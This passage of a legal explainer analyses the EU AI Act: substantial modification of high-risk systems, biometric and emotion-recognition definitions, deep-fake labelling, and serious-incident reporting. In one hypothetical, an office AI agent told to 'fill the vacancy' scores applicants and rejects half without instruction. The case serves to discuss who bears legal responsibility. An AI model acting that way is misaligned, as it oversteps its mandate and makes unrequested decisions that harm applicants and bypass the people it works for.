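- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. This includes general-purpose systems.

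For rebranding, the companies may divide the obligations differently by contract. In all three cases, the first provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council specified in the 2026 amendment that the first provider must, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing.

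The first provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exemption makes sense mainly for the third route, because in the other two the system is already high-risk. The exemption gives providers of general-purpose systems another reason to exclude high-risk uses.

Schnurr notes that the exemption may be incomplete. Article 25(4) requires suppliers of components to agree in writing on the assistance they will give the provider of a high-risk system, with no equivalent exception for suppliers that prohibited such use. A chatbot company could therefore be exempt from the duty to help a customer that repurposed its system but, as a supplier, still owe much the same help. Schnurr also finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the change, so a company that sells access to thousands of customers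 may never learn that one of them has built a recruitment tool.

### A recruitment tool that keeps changing

Schnurr wrote the paper in June 2026 for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series "support and/or input", though the paper states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Such companies have an interest in a narrow reading of "substantial modification", and Schnurr recommends that routine updates generally fall outside it. The examples are still useful because they change one thing at a time.

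A retailer buys a system that the vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs against a profile. The HR department later also uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds an analysis of video recordings. If the vendor's assessment anticipated none of this, Schnurr considers the changes likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider and have to carry out a conformity assessment. Schnurr does not settle whether four smaller changes would also be substantial modifications.

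**New job roles.** The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, including accountants and managers. This is still recruitment, so the same entry in Annex III applies. But the intended purpose includes the specific context of use, and the vendor assessed the system only for entry-level shop jobs. The new use looks like a substantial modification, since nobody has checked whether the system can judge accountants. It would not be a substantial modification if the vendor had originally assessed the system for all jobs at retailers.

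The HR department periodically retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications. If the vendor planned for this retraining and set limits on it, the change is not a substantial modification. It probably is one if the retraining makes the system noticeably worse for older applicants and the vendor's assessment did not allow for that.

The retailer uses the vendor's settings to give more weight to experience and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. A vendor that offers a setting should foresee its use, so adjustments within the range that the vendor assessed are not substantial modifications. The retailer has a problem if the vendor tested only the default settings, so it should ask which settings were tested before buying.

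If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and the accuracy of the system's predictions changes significantly, the system may need a new conformity assessment. The vendor is already the provider, so nobody's role changes. A line in the documentation saying "the model may be updated" shouldn't be enough to avoid a new assessment, because the vendor can't have assessed a model that didn't exist yet. But it could have specified in advance which tests any replacement must pass.

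All four answers depend on how broadly the vendor defined its initial assessment. As Schnurr observes, this gives vendors a strategic choice. A broad assessment costs more at the start but lets customers adapt the system, while a narrow one costs the vendor less but leaves customers with more of the risk of re-assessment.

### Systems without an initial assessment

The test in point 23 compares a changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose system that is not high-risk has had no conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare it with. Its users can become providers of a high-risk system only by changing its intended purpose.

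That is easy to establish when a company connects a chatbot to a program that filters CVs and returns a ranked shortlist. Schnurr contrasts this with a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. HR staff rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, although nobody decided to deploy a recruitment system. If such habits were enough to change the intended purpose, many ordinary employers would become providers.

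An occasional summary should not be enough to give the assistant a new purpose, but an employer that instructs its recruiters to use it to compare all applicants has effectively given it one. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, which might cover the summaries. But as Osborne Clarke notes, it never exempts systems that profile people, and systematically comparing applicants comes close to profiling.

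AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, are more difficult still. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to "fill the vacancy in Lyon", and the agent, without being told to, scores the applications and rejects half of them. Schnurr doubts that Article 25 suits such a case, because the high-risk purpose emerges from the agent's behaviour and not from anyone's decision to deploy it for that purpose. The Commission's draft offers a partial answer. If the provider marketed the agent for any office task without excluding recruitment, the agent was high-risk from the start and the provider is responsible. If the provider clearly excluded recruitment, the employer is more plausibly responsible, since its manager asked for a result that involved selecting people.

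Systems that have each been assessed can still cause problems in combination. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it, as planned in its assessment, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, but the second now receives scores unlike those its provider tested it on and may miss patients who are getting worse.

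According to Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one for classification if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The same applies to agents that coordinate their actions. This prevents a company from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. It doesn't settle who must reassess the systems the hospital combines when they come from four vendors, as in Schnurr's full example.

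### The separate test for modified models

The Commission uses a numerical test for general-purpose models, as opposed to systems. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

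By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A company that fine-tunes the whole model on 10 billion tokens of legal text uses 4.2 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the original. It would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold of one third, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Even then, its duties as a model provider would be limited to the modification.

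If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10²³ operations for a model without systemic risk. The company in the example would reach a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²² operations, after fine-tuning on roughly 80 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens would therefore make the company a provider if the developer had kept the size of the training run secret, but not if the developer had published it.

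The one-third test depends on how much compute is used to modify a model, whereas point 23 concerns the effects of a change. The legal company's fine-tuning run is too small to make the company a model provider. But if a retailer did equally light fine-tuning on the model inside its recruitment tool, and the tool began to rank women lower, the retailer could well have made a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

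The Act has no numerical threshold for modified systems, but the European Commission said in May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. In June, Schnurr described guidance on substantial modification as forthcoming too. Schnurr wants it to include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like those that already exist for medical software. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would add to providers' costs.

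## Biometric terms, deep fakes and serious incidents

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, and four involve biometrics. These are scraping the internet or CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, recognising emotions at work or in education, sorting people by certain protected characteristics, and identifying people remotely in real time in public spaces for law enforcement. Points 34 to 44 of Article 3 define most of the terms in these bans. The same terms determine which other biometric systems are high-risk and which require only a notice to the people concerned.

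### Biometric data

Point 34 defines biometric data as personal data that result from specific technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images or fingerprints. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses almost the same words but also requires that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person.

The legislators left out the GDPR's condition that biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification. In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the European Commission explains that the Act also aims to cover systems that use biometric data without identifying anyone. For example, a call-centre program can detect anger in a caller's voice without knowing who is calling. Under the GDPR's definition, its provider could argue that a few measurements of pitch and volume aren't biometric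 data because they cannot single anyone out.

Under Recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition, which gives some support for restoring the condition. But the recital also mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data. The condition would make little sense for those uses, so the Commission's reading seems right.

The data must still come from a person's body or behaviour. Typing rhythm is biometric data, but the typed words are not. A camera system uses biometric data if it follows someone by their face, but not if it follows a red scarf.

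### When identification is "remote"

Biometric identification, under point 35, establishes who someone is by comparing their biometric data with the data of individuals in a database. Verification, under point 36, only checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored image. Annex III leaves verification off the high-risk list because, according to recital 17, it is likely to affect people's rights less than systems that can process many people's biometric data without their participation.

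Under point 41, an identification system is "remote" if it identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. According to the Commission, people are actively involved only if they take part, for example by knowingly standing in front of a sensor. Telling them about cameras is not enough. A metro gate that opens when it recognises a passenger's face is therefore not remote, while ceiling cameras that search the crowd for faces are. Taking part need not be voluntary. The Commission counts a suspect whom police photograph in custody as actively involved, unless the suspect is unconscious.

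A system at the entrance to a power plant may compare each face with a database of everyone allowed to enter. The Commission gives this as an example of verification, although searching a whole database is closer to identification. The system still isn't remote, because people present themselves to the camera.

The Commission's treatment of passport gates is harder to follow. A gate that compares a traveller's face with the image in the passport's chip performs verification. If it also searches a criminal database for that face, the Commission calls it remote identification, even though the traveller stands in front of the same camera. Yet in another example, visitors to a fenced-off city square must face a scanner that checks them against a list of terrorism suspects, and the Commission considers them actively involved. One difference is that notices tell these visitors about the biometric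 checks, whereas the traveller may expect only a passport check. If that is the reason, active involvement requires people to knowingly take part in the search itself, and the final guidelines should state this.

A similar problem arises with "smart corridors", which let registered visitors walk into a stadium without stopping. The cameras also film people who haven't registered, so that staff can remove them. The Commission treats the system as not remote because the registered visitors take part, but it does not explain why the others should count as participants.

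The Commission also reads "reference database" broadly, so that a single photograph of a suspect can qualify if police search CCTV recordings for that person. This reading stops police from avoiding the rules by looking for one suspect at a time, but it fits awkwardly with point 35, which refers to the data of "individuals" in the plural. Software that only groups the faces in footage from one crime scene, without matching them to an outside database, does not count as remote identification.

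### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Point 39 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that detects drowsiness in drivers is outside the definition. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions. A system that counts how often a broadcaster's newsreaders smile is therefore outside the definition, unless it also infers from the smiles that they are happy. A provider cannot avoid the definition by calling anger an "attitude".

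Because point 39 requires the emotion to be inferred from biometric data, two products with the same purpose can face different rules. Software that an employer uses to infer frustration from how employees type is an emotion recognition system, and the Act bans it unless it serves medical or safety reasons. Software that infers the same frustration from what they write is outside point 39, though employees may see little difference. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data, so a court could extend it to text, although the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices limit it to biometric data. The distinction also affects AI companions, which may count as emotion recognition systems if they infer a user's mood from voice or video calls, but not if they only analyse the text of messages.

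Point 40 defines a biometric categorisation system as one that assigns people to categories based on their biometric data. It excludes a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Recital 16 gives the example of an online shop's filter that analyses a customer's face or body to show how a product would look on them. The filter is ancillary because it has no use apart from the shop. The exception would be unlikely to cover a shop that used the same analysis to sort customers by ethnic origin for advertising, since that use does not appear to be technically necessary.

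Categorisation can also occur in police work. If a witness describes a slim woman in her mid-thirties with dark hair and brown eyes, investigators can use software to find everyone in the footage who matches. The Commission regards this as possible categorisation because the software sorts people by bodily traits without establishing who they are.

The consequences depend on the use:

| System | Banned | High-risk | Notice under Article 50 |
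|---|---|---|---|
| Remote identification | Real-time use for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces, with narrow exceptions | Other permitted uses | No |
| Emotion recognition | At work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Other uses | Yes |
| Categorisation | To infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | To infer other sensitive traits, such as ethnic origin or health | Yes, even for age or gender |

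The notice duty has an exception for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

The line between race and ethnic origin is a weak point in the Act, which bans inferring race but only regulates inferring ethnic origin. The Commission's section on categorisation gives no test for telling them apart. One of its high-risk examples is an airport camera system that sorts travellers by ethnic origin, and the provider would run the risk that an authority might call this racial categorisation.

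The notice duty has applied since August 2026, but the high-risk duties for these systems start only in December 2027. Until then, a shop that estimates its customers' moods from their faces must tell them so but need not meet the requirements for deployers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's Article 50 guidelines refer readers to the high-risk guidelines and their examples for an explanation of both terms. The high-risk guidelines apparently remain a draft, so deployers must rely on examples that may change to comply with a duty already in force.

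### Deep fakes

Article 50 also requires deployers to label deep fakes. Point 60 defines a deep fake as an image, audio recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The definition does not cover text, but Article 50 has a separate rule for some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

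The Commission divides the definition of "deep fake" into four criteria. First, the content must closely resemble its subject, though it need not be identical. Second, the subject must be "existing". Third, the subject must be a person, object, place, entity or event. The Commission uses "entity" for animals and other living things. Fourth, the content must falsely appear authentic, meaning that it is what it purports to be, or truthful, meaning that what it shows is correct.

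The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to cover any subject that exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". A realistic video of an invented nurse recommending a painkiller can therefore be a deep fake. Only subjects that could not exist, such as dragons or elephants driving cars, are outside the definition.

The argument for this reading is that the labelling duty is meant to reduce deception, fraud and disinformation, and the nurse's video misleads patients just as much if she is invented. A narrow reading would also give deployers a reason to invent people instead of copying real ones, and authorities would have to find out whether a face belongs to a real person.

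The text supports a narrower reading. "Existing" does not ordinarily include things that merely could exist, and recital 134 repeats the word. The Commission's test for resemblance requires an objective comparison between the content and the subject it simulates, which is difficult if that subject does not exist. The Commission's reading also gives "existing" almost no effect, because a video of something that could not exist, such as a dragon, would rarely appear authentic anyway. A breach can also lead to a heavy fine, which is a good reason not to extend the duty beyond its wording.

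Either reading covers much harmful content. A fabricated explosion at a real railway station resembles an existing place, and a cloned voice resembles an existing person. The dispute matters mainly for wholly invented people and scenes, such as synthetic customers in advertisements. The argument from the text seems stronger in those cases, but the Court of Justice gives considerable weight to a law's purpose and could side with the Commission.

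The deployer's intentions are irrelevant, because point 60 concerns how the content would appear. A company that shows its staff a realistic avatar of the chief executive congratulating them on the year's results has made a deep fake, even if it meant well. An AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is can also be a deep fake, so the definition could affect a good deal of ordinary advertising. For example, a photographer who uses an image generator to make a burger look better may need to label the picture, but wouldn't need to if they used only careful lighting.

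When deciding whether content is a deep fake, the Commission considers everyone the deployer can reasonably expect to see it, including children and older people with little experience of AI. Content that would fool only those groups may still count as a deep fake. Deployers need not consider people outside the expected audience who see the content because others shared it. The Commission considers an average person instead when deciding whether people need to be told that they are talking to a machine.

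Content can also fall outside the definition because of what its audience expects. The Commission's examples include an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese, and a science programme whose presenter walks in front of an AI-manipulated animation of retreating glaciers. Film audiences expect generated backgrounds, but a digital replica of a dead actor is likely to be a deep fake. If the replica is part of an evidently artistic or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work.

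The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, which has applied since 2 December 2026, uses a different test of realism from the definition of a deep fake. The European Parliament and Council limit the ban to credible depictions of an identifiable person's face, voice or body. The setting may be absurd, and the ban can apply even if nobody would mistake the depiction for a real one.

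### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under point 49, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights;
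- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not define "incident" or "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. It says a malfunction includes any failure to reach the performance that the provider stated in the technical documentation. Even a misclassification or temporary downtime can qualify if it leads to one of the four harms.

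The Commission's test for causation is whether the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident. In one example, a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis by relying on an AI system's incorrect analysis of a medical image, and the treatment harms the patient. The system has indirectly caused the harm, even though the doctor made the decision. The Commission excludes harm due to users' own unexpected errors, but not harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

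The example explains the definition well, but incidents like it may rarely have to be reported under Article 73. Software that analyses medical images is usually a medical device, and Article 73(10) limits reports for such devices to infringements of fundamental rights. The Commission applies the same limit to Annex III systems in critical infrastructure and to much of finance, where other EU laws already require incident reports. For many high-risk systems, the only reportable harm is therefore an infringement of fundamental rights, the vaguest of the four harms in the definition.

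Point 49 uses "serious" for the other three harms but not for infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Commission still wants reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. It argues that Article 73 is about serious incidents, and that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action.

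The practical concern is reasonable, but the legal argument is circular because it uses the word "serious" to narrow the definition of "serious incident". The OECD, whose framework for reporting incidents the Commission seeks to follow, requires a "serious" violation at this point in its definition, but the EU legislators did not. The threshold also fits poorly with one of the Commission's examples of indirect causation, in which a person is refused a loan because a system wrongly flagged them as unreliable. That case would not be reportable unless the system treated many people the same way.

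DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are undefined or vague. The draft guidance clarifies some of them. To count, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Signs that a disruption is irreversible include the need to rebuild infrastructure and the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct. Some lists in the draft were unfinished, including the one on when a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable and report in its place.

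Providers must report immediately, and at the latest:

- 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident in general;
- 10 days after becoming aware of it if a person has died;
- 2 days after becoming aware of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

They may send an incomplete report first if they need more time to investigate.

Point 61 defines a widespread infringement as a breach of Union law protecting individuals' interests that harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests. The harm must affect people in at least two Member States other than the one where the breach originated or where the responsible company is based, or result from breaches with common features that the same operator commits in at least three Member States at once. Under the draft guidance, the two-day deadline applies only if the breach is also a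 serious incident. One vendor's recruitment system that rejects women in France, Spain and Poland could meet both definitions. The Commission's threshold would reduce the number of reports about fundamental rights, but many of the remaining ones could be due within two days.

### Whether providers must report already

Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission had apparently not published it by early December.

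It is also unclear whether the reporting duty has started. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which does not contain Article 73. However, before the amendment was adopted, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the high-risk duties that would start in late 2027.

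The later date seems more likely for systems in Annex III. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Until Article 6 applies, no provider can be certain that its system is high-risk. However, the legislators could have postponed Article 73 as well and did not. A provider whose recruitment system causes large-scale discrimination before December 2027 would be safer reporting it.

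### Incidents involving general-purpose models

The definition of "serious incident" in point 49 refers only to AI systems, but Article 55 also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Since August 2025, they have had to report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models.

The Commission acknowledges the mismatch and refers model providers to its guidelines on general-purpose models and to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code extends the term "serious incident" by also calling for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Such theft may not cause any of the four harms in point 49, at least not immediately. The Commission has also published a reporting template and, according to act legal's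 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model may have to report the same event under both Article 55 and Article 73. The 2026 amendment simplifies this somewhat. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office now exclusively supervises most such systems and will also receive serious incident reports about them.
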